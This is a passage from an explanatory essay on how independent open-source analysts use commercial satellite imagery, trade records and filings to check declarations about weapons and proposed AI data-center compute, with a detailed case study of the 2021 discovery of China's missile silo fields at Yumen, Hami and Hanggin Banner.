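# Independent open-source analysts as checks on weapons and AI compute declarations

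## Declarations, the people who check them, and the data open to outsiders

States that agree to limit a weapon usually also agree to declare how much of it they have. A declaration is a statement by a state or a company of what it holds, which others may check. Declarations have long covered missiles and nuclear material, and some researchers now propose extending them to AI chips and to the data centers where companies train and run AI systems. For most of the nuclear age, only international inspectors and the intelligence agencies of rival powers could check declarations. Satellite images have been sold commercially since the 1980s, and companies now sell customs records too. Researchers at universities, nonprofits and news outlets have used such data to find things that governments had not disclosed, including missile silo fields in China in 2021.

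### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything it lists is as described, and complete if it lists everything it should. Suppose a treaty obliges a state to list its missile bases, and the state lists 10 but has 12. Inspectors visit all 10 and find what the list describes at each one. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because it omits two bases.

Checking that a declaration is correct means examining a limited number of listed bases. Checking that it is complete means searching for unlisted ones, which could be anywhere in the country. Finding a single unlisted base proves the declaration incomplete, but how much a failure to find any supports the declaration depends on how thorough the search was. If two bases are missing from the list, and each is equally likely to be anywhere in the country regardless of where the other is, searchers who cover half the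 territory have a 75 percent chance of finding at least one and a 25 percent chance of finding both. If they cover 90 percent, the chance of missing both drops to 1 percent. These figures assume that searchers recognize a base when they look at one, and a state with something to hide will try to make its bases hard to recognize.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, used to verify what a state reported on the tacit assumption that its first report was complete. Richard Hooper, who had managed the agency's reform program, described this practice in an IAEA (2003) article. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in the early 1990s discredited it. In 1991 the agency's board ordered a check of whether South Africa's first report was complete. The process was long but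 eventually succeeded, and South African officials cooperated with it. North Korea also cooperated at first, but did so less and less as inconsistencies surfaced, and in 2003 the agency still could not draw any conclusion about whether its report was complete. Hooper held that nobody can effectively assess completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state. If he is right, outsiders can never certify that a state's list is complete, though they can sometimes show that something is missing.

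Proposals for AI divide the task in the same way. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking declared uses of computing power from establishing that there are no undeclared uses, including hidden data centers. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) bases a possible AI declaration on the itemized inventory that nuclear facilities file, which gives the type, quantity, form and location of all material. A data center's inventory would list its chips, other processors, memory, networking hardware and cooling systems. Krawec rates the idea as hard to realize soon because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

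Krawec would also keep these inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. An outside analyst who finds a missile base in the invented country therefore cannot tell whether it is one of the 10 on the list or one of the 2 left off. The analyst can compare the find with the state's public statements and then issue a challenge, which is a public or formal claim that a declaration is wrong or incomplete, made so that the declarer must answer it. If the list is secret, only the state and the inspectors can say immediately whether the challenge is justified.

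### Who does the checking

Inspectors have the best evidence because they enter sites, count what is there and take samples. But they need the host state's permission, which a state will not give for a base it denies having.

Rival states rely on their own tools to check treaties from a distance, such as spy satellites and signal interception, which need no permission from the state being checked. Arms control treaties call these tools national technical means. Pabian (2015) writes in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* that satellite photographs became the mainstay of American treaty checking in the Cold War, although Soviet concealment still left significant gaps in what the West knew. Writers on AI sometimes use the term more loosely. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) apply it to anything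 a government can do without the suspect's consent, including rewarding whistleblowers and tracking large payments.

When a government publishes a photograph from its national technical means, such as spy satellites, it also reveals how good its cameras are, so it may prefer to publish only its conclusion. Better satellites do not solve this problem. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among six main ways to verify an AI agreement, but say one of its drawbacks is that it is "harder for third parties to verify".

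An outside analyst is a researcher at a university, nonprofit, news outlet or similar body who is not acting for a government and uses only data that others can also obtain. Open-source analysis means drawing conclusions from such data. For Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, for example, analysts used commercial images to follow activity at nuclear test sites from July 2023 to March 2024. A British government program supported the project, so independence can be a matter of degree. Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open-source information among the "less robust" supplements to their six main methods. Their judgment is about how much outsiders can detect, not whether the accused believe them.

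### What satellite images show and what they cost

Most satellite imagery is described by its resolution, which is the ground size of one pixel, and its revisit rate, which is how often a satellite system photographs the same place.

Sentinel-2, a pair of satellites run by the European Space Agency (ESA), provides free images. ESA's *Facts and figures* gives a resolution of 10 m in visible light, an image strip 290 km wide and a return to the same place every five days. A building of 50 by 30 m fills 15 pixels. An analyst can see that somebody has cleared ground and built something large, and can date the work to within a few days if the sky is clear, but can seldom tell what it is.

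The American company Planet flies a fleet of very small satellites that tries to photograph nearly all land every day at a resolution of about 3 m. At that resolution, the same building fills some 170 pixels, enough to show its outline and the roads leading to it. Clouds spoil many of the pictures, and the cameras work only where the sun is more than 10 degrees above the horizon, which leaves gaps in northern winters.

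Single objects become recognizable at resolutions finer than 1 m. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists buildings, fences and gates, roads, vehicles, and fresh earthworks as features an analyst can pick out at an ordinary industrial site. Pabian notes that at 31 cm one can tell a sedan from a station wagon. The table compares the free and daily images with three products from the European company Airbus. The technical figures come from Airbus' *Optical Satellite Imagery* (2024), and the prices come from an American reseller's price list, LandInfo (2026).

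| Images | Resolution | Width of strip or scene | Frequency | Pixels on a 50 × 30 m building | Price per km² (archive / new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 290 km | every 5 days | 15 | free |
| PlanetScope (Planet) | 3 m | 32.5 km | near-daily | about 170 | on request |
| SPOT 6/7 | 1.5 m | 60 km | up to daily, to order | about 670 | $2.50 / $3.50 |
| Pléiades | 0.5 m | 20 km | up to daily, to order | 6,000 | $12.50 / $21.25 |
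| Pléiades Neo | 0.3 m | 14 km | daily, to order | about 16,700 | $22.50 / $32.50 |

A camera can record only so many pixels at a time, so sharper images, in which each pixel covers less ground, cover a narrower strip. Dividing the width of each strip by the size of a pixel gives about 29,000 pixels for Sentinel-2, 40,000 for SPOT and Pléiades, and 47,000 for Pléiades Neo. These counts differ by a factor of less than two, although the resolutions differ by a factor of 33. Halving the pixel size also quadruples the number of pixels per square kilometer that the satellite has to store and send down. Planet gets its wide coverage at 3 m by using many satellites, with more than 300 in orbit in 2021.

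Because of these limits, checking that a declaration is complete costs far more than checking that it is correct. Suppose the invented state covers 500,000 km², about the area of Spain. An analyst can buy archived half-meter Pléiades images of its 10 declared bases, at the minimum order of 25 km² each, for about $3,100 in total. Covering the whole country once at the same resolution would cost $6.25 million at list price, and the images would be out of date as soon as the state began building at a new site. University researchers pay half and large orders earn discounts, but these don't close the gap. Outside analysts therefore search free or daily images, or follow leads from news reports, and buy sharp images only of the few places that look odd.

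Once analysts know where to look, they can check a site often. *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification* (Moric, 2022) surveyed 300 satellite systems with a resolution of 5 m or better whose images were publicly available in September 2021. In a simulation that treated them as one fleet, the satellites could photograph the newly found Chinese silo fields every few hours, sharply enough to detect new construction and the loading of missiles. An analyst would still have to order and pay for the images.

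Other sensors can detect some things that ordinary satellite images miss. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and metal objects such as vehicles and fences stand out in their images. Heat sensors have a coarse resolution but can show that a plant is running. Pabian describes how a free heat image from September 2014 showed a warm patch at one corner of North Korea's uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Sharper ordinary images of that corner revealed two banks of cooling units. White deposits beside them, probably frozen vapor, suggested that both had been running by January of that year. None of these sensors shows what is under a roof, and the Federation of American Scientists accepts that ordinary satellite images cannot directly show the chips in a data center.

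### Trade data, permits and filings

Outside analysts can also use trade data, which are the customs and shipping records filed when goods cross a border. A full record lists the importer, the exporter, the date, a product code, the quantity or weight, the value and the country the goods came from. Companies collect these records in databases and sell access to them. Coverage is uneven because some governments release records of individual shipments, while others release only monthly totals for each kind of product.

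Customs records do not show where goods went after crossing the border or what the buyer did with them, and the listed importer may be a trading firm buying for someone else. Product codes are also broad. The international heading for computers, 8471, covers laptops as well as servers. Smuggled goods have a false record or none, and goods made domestically have no import record. Wasil and colleagues say a state could defeat customs analysis of AI chips by making chips locally or using older ones.

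Trade data provide totals that can help show whether a declaration is complete. Suppose that each missile base in the invented country needs four cranes of a type that only foreign firms make, and that records show 48 imported. The 10 declared bases account for 40. The other eight might be spares or might be in a shipyard, but the state now has to explain them, and nobody has had to search 500,000 km² to find the discrepancy. Hooper described IAEA evaluators making the same kind of comparison between a state's imports of specified equipment and its declared nuclear program. For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in chip imports far beyond what known data centers need. Such a mismatch does not show where the extra equipment is. Satellite images give a precise location but often leave analysts guessing about what is inside.

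Building permits, company filings and press announcements cost little or nothing and can give the address, owner and planned size of a site, but the people who write them have their own interests. The Federation of American Scientists found mismatches between company announcements and satellite images at two data centers, one in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and the other in Memphis, Tennessee.

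### How civilians gained access

In the 1960s only governments had satellite images. By Pabian's account, the first American spy satellites had a resolution of about 12 m, and by 1972 the same program had reached 1.5 m. That year the United States also launched Landsat, a civilian satellite with a resolution of 80 m, whose images anyone could obtain. These images were nearly useless for checking a treaty, although the CIA judged in 1975 that foreign governments might use them to map cities, airports and even some unprotected missile sites.

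France's SPOT-1, launched in early 1986 with a resolution of 10 m, was the first satellite to provide commercial images sharp enough to be useful. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded that April, SPOT and Landsat images gave the public a view of the site that did not come from the Soviet government, though the images were days apart. Researchers began to ask what such images could do for arms control, and by 1990 they had made a set of forecasts that Pabian later assessed. He finds they were largely right to expect mistakes by untrained analysts, quarrels over who could shut off the supply of images, and some loss of credibility for official intelligence. They were wrong to expect that commercial images would never get sharper than 1 m and that only a select few could afford them.

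A 1992 American law let companies sell satellite images at 1 m resolution, and by early 2000 one satellite, Ikonos, was delivering them. Outside analysts were soon using pictures of this quality to study targets such as Iran's underground enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2005, Google Earth made a large archive of images free to anyone with a home computer. Resolution reached 50 cm in 2008 and 31 cm in 2014, the year the United States loosened its limit on what companies could sell. Satellites also began taking pictures more often. One company's satellites photographed a reactor building at Fukushima a minute before it exploded in March 2011 and again three minutes after.

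Archived pictures once cost $3,000 to $4,000 a frame. By 2015 an analyst could buy 25 km² for $350, partly because sellers had begun to accept smaller orders. Pabian gives a cheaper example from late 2014, when Iranian media reported that the country's nuclear chief had visited a waste store under construction near the town of Anarak. A search on Google Earth turned up a likely site, and a more recent picture of it cost $10 through a phone app. Prices have hardly changed since. The 2015 price works out to $14 per km², and in January 2026 LandInfo charged $12.50 to $15 per km² for archived half-meter color images from the main suppliers.

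Satellite coverage expanded after 2015. Europe launched its two Sentinel-2 satellites in 2015 and 2017 and made the images free. Planet launched 88 small satellites in February 2017 and 48 more that July, and reached near-daily coverage of all land that year. Until then, someone usually had to decide in advance that a place was worth photographing. Now an analyst who becomes interested in a site can look back through years of images, even if nobody asked for that site to be photographed. Planet's *Owl* satellites, still in development, are meant to provide the same coverage at about 1 m resolution.

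More companies now sell satellite images too, including some outside the West. In an online supplement to the 2022 survey, Moric lists several Chinese companies that offer images at 1 m resolution or better, and Russian satellites whose images are sold through resellers. An official in Beijing who doubts an American researcher's claim about a site can order an image of the same coordinates from a Chinese firm, but has no such way to check a claim from the CIA.

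That difference raises the question of whether outside analysts' challenge can influence the accused government when an intelligence agency's would not, and the analysts' value depends on the answer. The government in the example already knows that it has 12 bases, so the challenge matters only if it leads the government to give a real answer, correct its list or let inspectors in, when it would have dismissed the same claim from a rival's spies as a fabrication.

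## How researchers found China's missile silo fields in 2021

In the summer of 2021, researchers using publicly available satellite images found three fields of missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. A silo is a deep shaft with a heavy lid that holds a missile ready for launch. China had about 20 silos in service at the time, all for the DF-5, an old liquid-fuel missile, and kept most of its roughly 110 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on mobile launchers. The new fields have 320 silos. Beijing had said nothing about them, so its response gives a first indication of whether outsiders can make a government answer.

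### From Jilantai to Yumen

The researchers could recognize the silos because they had already seen China build some. In 2019 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists discovered a missile training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. According to the Federation's *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, published in late 2021, work on one silo there began in July 2019. By early August, satellite images showed a deep hole 6 m wide inside a shallower one 14 to 15 m wide, and a month later the builders put a shelter over it. Such shelters hide the work from satellites, but they also keep out sandstorms and stop concrete from freezing in winters when temperatures fall below −25°C. The first four shelters at Jilantai were solid structures that looked like large garages. In early 2021 crews there covered 10 more sites with inflatable domes like those used for indoor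 tennis courts, each covering about 4,125 m².

Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, knew these shelters well. He had been compiling a list of units in China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, with Jeffrey Lewis, who ran the center's East Asia program, and another colleague. In 2021 Eveleth and Lewis spent weeks searching northwestern China in Planet's near-daily satellite images, which have a resolution of 3 m. One of the Jilantai domes fills about 460 pixels in such an image, enough to recognize its shape.

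Lewis and Eveleth (2021) found the same domes in the desert near Yumen, a city in Gansu province. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, they counted 120 construction sites, each about 3 km from its nearest neighbor, spread over some 700 square miles (1,800 km²). The Washington Post reported the find on June 30 with a count of 119, and the Anchorage Daily News (2021) also carried the report.

The domes were the main evidence. At sites that had no dome yet, crews were digging circular pits. Lewis and Eveleth also saw partly buried structures that they thought might be launch control centers, each connected to ten silo sites by trenches, presumably for communications cables. At Jilantai, analysts had seen silo parts outside the shelters. The case for Yumen therefore rested on its resemblance to a place where they had seen more of the work, and the Federation cautioned that identical domes do not prove identical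 construction underneath.

Lewis and Eveleth first said in conversations that construction had begun after February 2021, but they later corrected themselves. Planet had photographed the desert all along, and a closer look at older images showed them that construction had begun in March 2020. They wrote that they had "simply overlooked some earlier construction". The Federation later established that the first 11 shelters at Yumen, built between March and October 2020, were solid structures and not domes, which may be why people looking for domes missed them. The correction did not change the number of silos, and most of the building did take place after February 2021. But it moved the start of the program 11 months earlier, which matters to anyone trying to work out when Beijing decided to build.

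### Why sharper images alone would have missed it

One high-resolution image covers about 30 square miles (78 km²). Lewis and Eveleth argue that detecting and characterizing the field with such images alone would have been impossible, and some arithmetic supports them. In a triangular grid with 3 km sides, each silo has about 7.8 km² to itself, so one image would show about ten domes. Covering all 700 square miles would take at least 23 images. At the list price of $12.50 per km² for archived half-meter images, they would cost about $23,000, which a research center could pay if it knew where to look.

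Nobody searched for the silo fields with high-resolution images. Gansu province alone covers more than 400,000 km², which would have required over 5,000 sharp images at a cost of more than $5 million, and the second field was in a different province-level region. Archived images would probably not have helped either, since customers seldom order sharp pictures of empty desert, and any picture of Yumen from before February 2021 would have shown little construction. Planet's 3 m images were therefore more important for finding the field than for studying it. Once those images had given them the location, Lewis and Eveleth turned to sharper pictures and began working with Planet to choose areas for daily high-resolution photographs, so the whole effort depended on one American company.

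Published figures for the area of the Yumen field vary widely. The Federation gave about 800 km² in 2021 and now gives 1,110 km², while Lewis and Eveleth gave 1,800 km². A regular grid of 120 silos 3 km apart would cover about 935 km², so the Federation's figures probably describe the field itself. The Post described two separate areas of desert, so the largest figure may include the land between them.

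### Hami and Hanggin Banner

Less than four weeks later, Matt Korda, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, spotted a second, similar grid near Hami in eastern Xinjiang, 380 km northwest of Yumen. The Federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* describes domes identical to those at Yumen and Jilantai, with the same spacing of about 3 km, over some 800 km². The work was at a much earlier stage. Construction had begun in the southeastern corner in March 2021, and by late July crews had put up 14 domes and cleared the soil for another 19 silos. Only those 33 sites showed any work, so the Federation projected the total of about 110 silos from the outline of the grid on the ground. It now counts 110 silos there, which matches the projection.

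Roderick Lee found the third field, at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, and his finding became public on August 12. Bugos and Masterson (2021), in *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, report at least 29 silos under construction there, 13 of them under domes. Lee worked for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's Air University, so he was not an outside analyst in the sense used here. A Chinese official could fairly call his finding a claim by the American military.

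Anyone could still check Lee's claim without trusting him or his employer, because he used free Sentinel-2 images, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*. At 10 m resolution, a dome at Hanggin Banner fills fewer than 50 pixels. But by August analysts knew which pattern to look for, and a regular grid of bright spots in open desert stands out even when each spot is blurred. Lewis, one of the people behind the first find, later had a government role himself, on an advisory board to the US Secretary of State from 2022 to 2025.

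The table compares the first reports with the newest count, which comes from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the Federation's regular survey of China's arsenal. Some sources call the Hanggin Banner field Ordos or Yulin.

| Field | Found by | Made public | Sites with visible work at the time | Silos in 2026 count | Area in 2026 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
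| Yumen | Eveleth and Lewis, James Martin Center | June 30, 2021 | about 120 | 120 | 1,110 km² |
| Hami | Korda, Federation of American Scientists | July 26, 2021 | 33 | 110 | 1,030 km² |
| Hanggin Banner | Lee, US Air Force's Air University | August 12, 2021 | at least 29 | 90 | 830 km² |

### What was under the domes

In the summer of 2021, observers could still doubt that these were silos. A rival explanation, which also appeared in Chinese media, was that China was building wind farms. Wind turbines stand in regular patterns in the same deserts, and each needs a round foundation and a road.

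The Federation tested this explanation by looking at another Chinese site, where structures formed a similar pattern but stood much closer together. Sharper images showed that those structures were wind turbine sites, far smaller than the domes and quite different in shape. The Federation also found signs that some turbines might be built between the silos at Yumen. Some American silos stand close to turbines too, so a few turbines at Yumen would not show whether it was a silo field.

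A radar image that Capella Space took of one dome shelter at Yumen in July showed little beyond the frame of the airlock and some activity in the center, where the silo hole should be. Better evidence came when the builders began to take the shelters down. By late 2021 they had removed more than 40, at least 29 of them at Yumen. Images of those sites showed what looked like a silo hatch on a raised mound of earth, surrounded by small buildings, and an access road with curves wide enough for a missile transporter. The silos at Jilantai had the same features, and a satellite had photographed what appeared to be crews loading a missile there.

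After reviewing hundreds of images, the Federation said it was "increasingly confident" it was looking at silos. It still called them "suspected" and "apparent" silos throughout, and it warned of confirmation bias, particularly if there were relevant sites that nobody had yet spotted. That caution was reasonable in 2021, but the Pentagon has since listed all three fields as missile brigades, and the Federation's survey no longer uses those qualifiers.

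### Missiles and decoys

Even a perfect view of the silo hatches could not show how many missiles China would put under them. Of the two researchers who discovered the Yumen field, Eveleth was neutral on this question, while Lewis strongly leaned toward thinking that China was building more silos than missiles, so that an attacker would have to target every silo to be sure of destroying the few that held missiles.

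The idea has an American precedent. In the late 1970s the United States planned to hide 200 of its new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, 23 for each missile, and to move them around in a "shell game". Lewis and Eveleth point out that the layout at Yumen looks much more like the plans for that scheme than like older Chinese missile bases. They also quote the scholars John W. Lewis and Hua Di, who wrote in 1992 that China had studied the American plans and then built a large number of bogus silos, which were shallow holes disguised to look real.

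The evidence of late 2021 counts against shallow fakes, which would hardly need climate-controlled domes, control centers and months of work at each site. But proof that the silos were real could not rule out a shell game, which needs real silos because a missile may end up in any of them. Vipin Narang, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the New York Times in July 2021 that building silos "doesn't mean you have to fill them all with missiles".

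The images were consistent with anywhere from 10 to 690 additional warheads, depending on how many silos China filled and with which missile. The Federation estimated that China's ICBMs could carry about 185 warheads in 2021. If China put a single-warhead missile in each of the 230 silos at Yumen and Hami, the total would rise to 415. If it used the DF-41, a newer missile that the Federation assumed would carry three warheads, the total would be 875. At the American ratio of one missile to 23 shelters, the 230 silos would hold only 10 missiles, adding as few as 10 warheads.

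Lewis and Eveleth thought in 2021 that the silos were probably for the DF-41 missile, but that also now looks doubtful. The Pentagon now believes that they hold missiles of the smaller DF-31 class. In support of this, China showed a vehicle at a military parade in September 2025 carrying a canister marked "DF-31BJ". The J probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the Chinese military's word for a silo. Kristensen and colleagues leave open the possibility that the fields will hold a mixture of missiles.

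### How many silos hold missiles now

The Pentagon's annual report on China's military said in 2024 that China had loaded at least some of the new silos. The next edition, from December 2025, estimated that China had "likely loaded more than 100" (Breaking Defense, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists called a valuable update. That is roughly a third of the 320 silos. If the estimate is right, it rules out a shell game at anything like the American ratio, but it doesn't show whether China will fill the rest.

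Outside analysts have not been able to confirm the figure. Kristensen and colleagues searched different types of images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three fields. They add that loading may still have taken place without anyone seeing it in commercial images. The fleet of 300 satellite systems in Moric's simulation could have detected a missile being loaded, but no research group can direct such a fleet or pay for all its images.

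In images from April and May 2024, the Federation saw camouflage structures covering more than 30 silos at Yumen. Their purpose was puzzling at first, because they were too low for anyone to load a missile underneath. A few months earlier, American press reports had described an intelligence finding that corruption in the Rocket Force had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. The Federation concluded that crews were probably repairing or replacing the lids. This explanation fits the images well, but analysts would have been unlikely to reach it from the images alone.

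The Federation's estimate of the whole Chinese stockpile has a similar weakness. It now stands at about 620 warheads, close to the Pentagon's "low 600s". The Federation says it can reproduce the Pentagon's number from the forces it can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, where the Pentagon says the missiles are. The two figures therefore should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Kristensen and colleagues warn that governments and private researchers can create an echo chamber by building on each other's estimates, sometimes without the reader knowing it. They also note that American officials rarely publish evidence for their statements about China's forces.

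Outsiders can still follow construction closely, and it continues at all three fields. Since early 2025, crews have been tunneling into a mountain between the two halves of the Yumen field, next to what the Federation believes is the field's headquarters. They had finished two tunnel entrances by March 2026. Hami has two underground complexes with eight entrances between them. Kristensen and colleagues think such places could store warheads, but satellite images cannot show whether they do. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, May 2026) describes a spreading network of other military sites near the silos, based on satellite images.

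### How Beijing responded

The Chinese government mostly said nothing. Its Foreign Ministry and its embassy in Washington did not reply when the Washington Post asked about Yumen. On July 30, 2021, the ministry told the Associated Press that it was "not aware" of the situation at Hami. Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the Communist Party, condemned the Yumen claim. A month before the Yumen find, the newspaper had published *Cornerstone of China's Strategic Deterrence against the US* (Hu, 2021), in which its editor called for more nuclear missiles and warheads.

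At the end of 2021, the Chinese government had neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were missile silos. In July 2026, Kristensen and colleagues wrote that it still had not denied the three fields and had "barely acknowledged" them. Chinese officials did criticize the Pentagon, calling its annual reports sensationalized and exaggerated and accusing it of spreading false narratives.

This contrast is only thin evidence that public images are harder to dismiss than a rival's intelligence. An official who denied that anything was there would have been contradicting pictures that any journalist could buy. But the Pentagon's reports also mention the silo fields, and Beijing has objected to those reports in general terms without denying the fields in particular. Beijing may simply have stayed silent to keep its rivals guessing about how many missiles it had, as a shell game would require.

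The silence broke slightly at the end of July 2026. The Russian state outlet RT (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, described a Chinese state television documentary in which Cui Daohu, an officer in a Rocket Force engineering unit, talked about building missile positions. Cui called them the country's "strategic trump cards" and said that each one his unit completed let China deploy more strategic weapons and have them ready sooner. In September the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, in *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), called this the first time since 2021 that a source directly connected to the Chinese state had spoken publicly about the silo project.

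That is probably too generous. According to the newspaper's headline, China admitted for the first time what it keeps in the silos, but in RT's account Cui did not name a missile. RT thought he was describing silos for the old DF-5. China is also building about 30 DF-5 silos, in mountains far from the three desert fields at Yumen, Hami and Hanggin Banner. If RT is right, Cui may not have been talking about the desert fields. At most, Beijing acknowledged after five years, in a program meant to celebrate the builders, that it had been building silos, but it gave no number that anyone could check.

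### What Washington knew

The White House and the Pentagon did not answer the Post's questions in June 2021 either, but the American military soon welcomed the findings. On August 12 Admiral Charles Richard, the head of Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, told a conference in Alabama that he usually had to pay people to do such work. He suggested that anyone who enjoyed looking at commercial images of China should "keep looking". Strategic Command also rejected the wind-farm explanation and pointed the public to the New York Times report on Hami rather than releasing its own images.

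The discoveries were useful to the Pentagon, which was arguing for an expensive renewal of American nuclear weapons. The War Zone observed that some people who had doubted the Pentagon's warnings about China's nuclear growth changed their minds after seeing the silos. Republicans in Congress said the discoveries confirmed what the Trump administration had been reporting. The skeptics whom the images persuaded were American critics of the Pentagon rather than the Chinese government.

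It is still unclear whether American intelligence already knew about the fields, though there were hints that it knew something. The Pentagon's reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020 all said China appeared to be considering silos for the DF-41, and the 2020 report discussed the silos at Jilantai. In April 2021, two months before the Yumen story, Richard told Congress that China was undergoing a "breathtaking expansion" that included a growing arsenal of ICBMs. On the day the third field became public, he said to keep looking, which some took as a hint that there was more to find.

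None of this proves that the United States had found Yumen first. Officials' statements about an expansion could have referred to mobile missiles, submarines or the silos at Jilantai. It would be surprising if American spy satellites had missed more than 100 large domes going up in open desert, but that is an inference from what the satellites can do, and officials' public statements in 2021 did not settle the question. *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China's missile program* (2021), a commentary published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, can be misread as being about who knew first, but it is about who told the public. It argues that political leaders have less freedom to decide how to handle such news when private analysts can publish it.

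### China had declared nothing

The silo fields were also easy to find. Lewis and Eveleth note that silos are "extremely easy to identify with satellites", and these stood in open desert, in a regular pattern, under a type of shelter that analysts already knew. The success at Yumen is therefore weak evidence of how outsiders would do against a state that builds in scattered places or inside ordinary buildings. It also does not rule out a fourth field. In late 2021 the Federation knew of no other group of inflatable domes on this scale in China, but China has also built silos under solid shelters, as at Jilantai.

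The analysts who found the silos exposed a secret, but they had no declaration to check. China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, and no treaty requires it to list its silos. The nearest thing to a declaration was China's stated policy of keeping its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, and in a November 2025 white paper it repeated that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race", according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. The Federation of American Scientists thought that some 250 new silos were anything but minimal. But Beijing has never said how many weapons the minimum is, so no count of silos can prove its claim to a minimum force false.

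If China had signed a treaty and declared the 20 silos it had in service, it would have had to respond to a dated image of a hatch at Yumen by adding the site to the list or explaining why it did not belong there. Inspectors could also have asked to see the site. In 2021 nobody had the right to demand an explanation, and Beijing did not offer one.

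## Three views of what outside analysts can add

If a treaty did oblige a government to answer a challenge, it might matter who made the challenge. Writers disagree about how much. Some think open evidence makes outside analysts more believable than any spy agency. Others think the Chinese or Russian government sees American researchers who use American satellite images as part of the American side. Still others consider trust secondary, because even an analyst everyone trusts cannot see inside a silo or a data center.

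The accused government usually knows whether it is guilty, so a challenge seldom works by telling it something new. Müller (2023), in *Satellites and the Changing Politics of Transparency in World Politics*, describes three ways in which exposing a state's activities can pressure it: through the accusing country's public, through governments and people elsewhere, and through the accused state's own public. All three depend on whether people believe the accuser. Sometimes the accused leaders must also decide what to believe. They may not know what one of their companies has built, or they may know they are innocent and wonder whether the accuser has made an honest mistake or is trying to learn secrets. They also have to judge charges against their rivals.

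### Evidence that anyone can check

The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg made much of the case for outside analysts in an August 2021 Washington Post commentary on the silo discoveries. They stressed that private satellites took the pictures and think tanks analyzed them, with "no high-level security clearances required". Matt Korda, who found the Hami field, made a similar case in a 2026 essay for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, writing that open-source tools in well-trained hands are "extremely powerful engines for investigation". None of the three said outright that Beijing would believe a researcher over the CIA, but the arguments for that view start from the facts they describe.

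One reason is that anyone can repeat the work, including a skeptical official in Beijing using images from a Chinese company. Someone could still forge open data, but the forgery would have to match what other suppliers' satellites recorded. The American report *Open and Crowd-Sourced Data* recommends this kind of check against independent sources. Repeating the work also catches honest mistakes, such as the wrong start date that Lewis and Eveleth first gave for Yumen.

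Outside analysts also have no secret source to protect. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg think that Washington probably knew about the silos long before the researchers did, and may have kept quiet to avoid revealing how. Once others had published the finding, Strategic Command could confirm it without exposing a source. Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, explains that agencies hesitate to disclose evidence because almost any disclosure lets an adversary infer something about sources and methods, which may cause an intelligence failure later. If an agency withholds its evidence, its audience has to take the conclusion on trust.

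Finally, outsiders may have less to gain from a false charge than an intelligence agency, which works for a government that usually wants something from the accused. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British leaders cited intelligence that the country had banned weapons, but the search afterward found no stockpiles. The researchers who found China's silos had, if anything, a reason to play them down. Müller notes that the James Martin Center and the Federation of American Scientists traditionally argue for nuclear restraint, and their discoveries helped their opponents in the American debate.

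An invented example shows how much an accuser's motive can matter. Suppose an official in a neutral country hears that a large building abroad is an undeclared AI data center. The official believes that 100 of every 1,000 buildings like it are undeclared data centers. The official also expects a rival's intelligence agency to report 80 percent of the real ones and 40 percent of the other buildings, because its government benefits from false reports too. The agency would then report 80 real data centers and 360 other buildings, so only 18 percent of its reports would be true. If outside analysts also report 80 percent of the real ones but only 8 percent of the other buildings, they make 72 false reports, and 53 percent of their reports are true.

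In survey experiments, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, found that commercial satellite images shifted public opinion and could weaken or strengthen the effect of a government's own claims, depending on what the images showed. This is some evidence that outsiders can put pressure on a government through the public. It doesn't show how officials in an accused state would respond, since they have their own experts and their own reasons to disbelieve such images.

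Baker and colleagues also expect a state to trust a third party more easily than a rival, but for a different reason. Their concern is that verifiers with access to data centers could steal secrets or tamper with equipment. This hardly applies to analysts who use satellite images, since they need no access. Baker and colleagues add that third parties may take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of major states.

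Outside analysts' work may also be hard for others to repeat. Ashdown points out that more specialized images, such as those from radar satellites, take skill to interpret and may cost too much for some analysts. Access can depend on social connections and on the supplier's own rules. The quality of outside work probably varies widely, and no body can enforce standards on people who publish what amounts to expert opinion. Some analysts fit every available scrap into one compelling story when they should first assess each piece on its own. A foreign ministry will need longer to check the reasoning than to check the coordinates, which it can do in an afternoon.

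### Analysts who belong to one side

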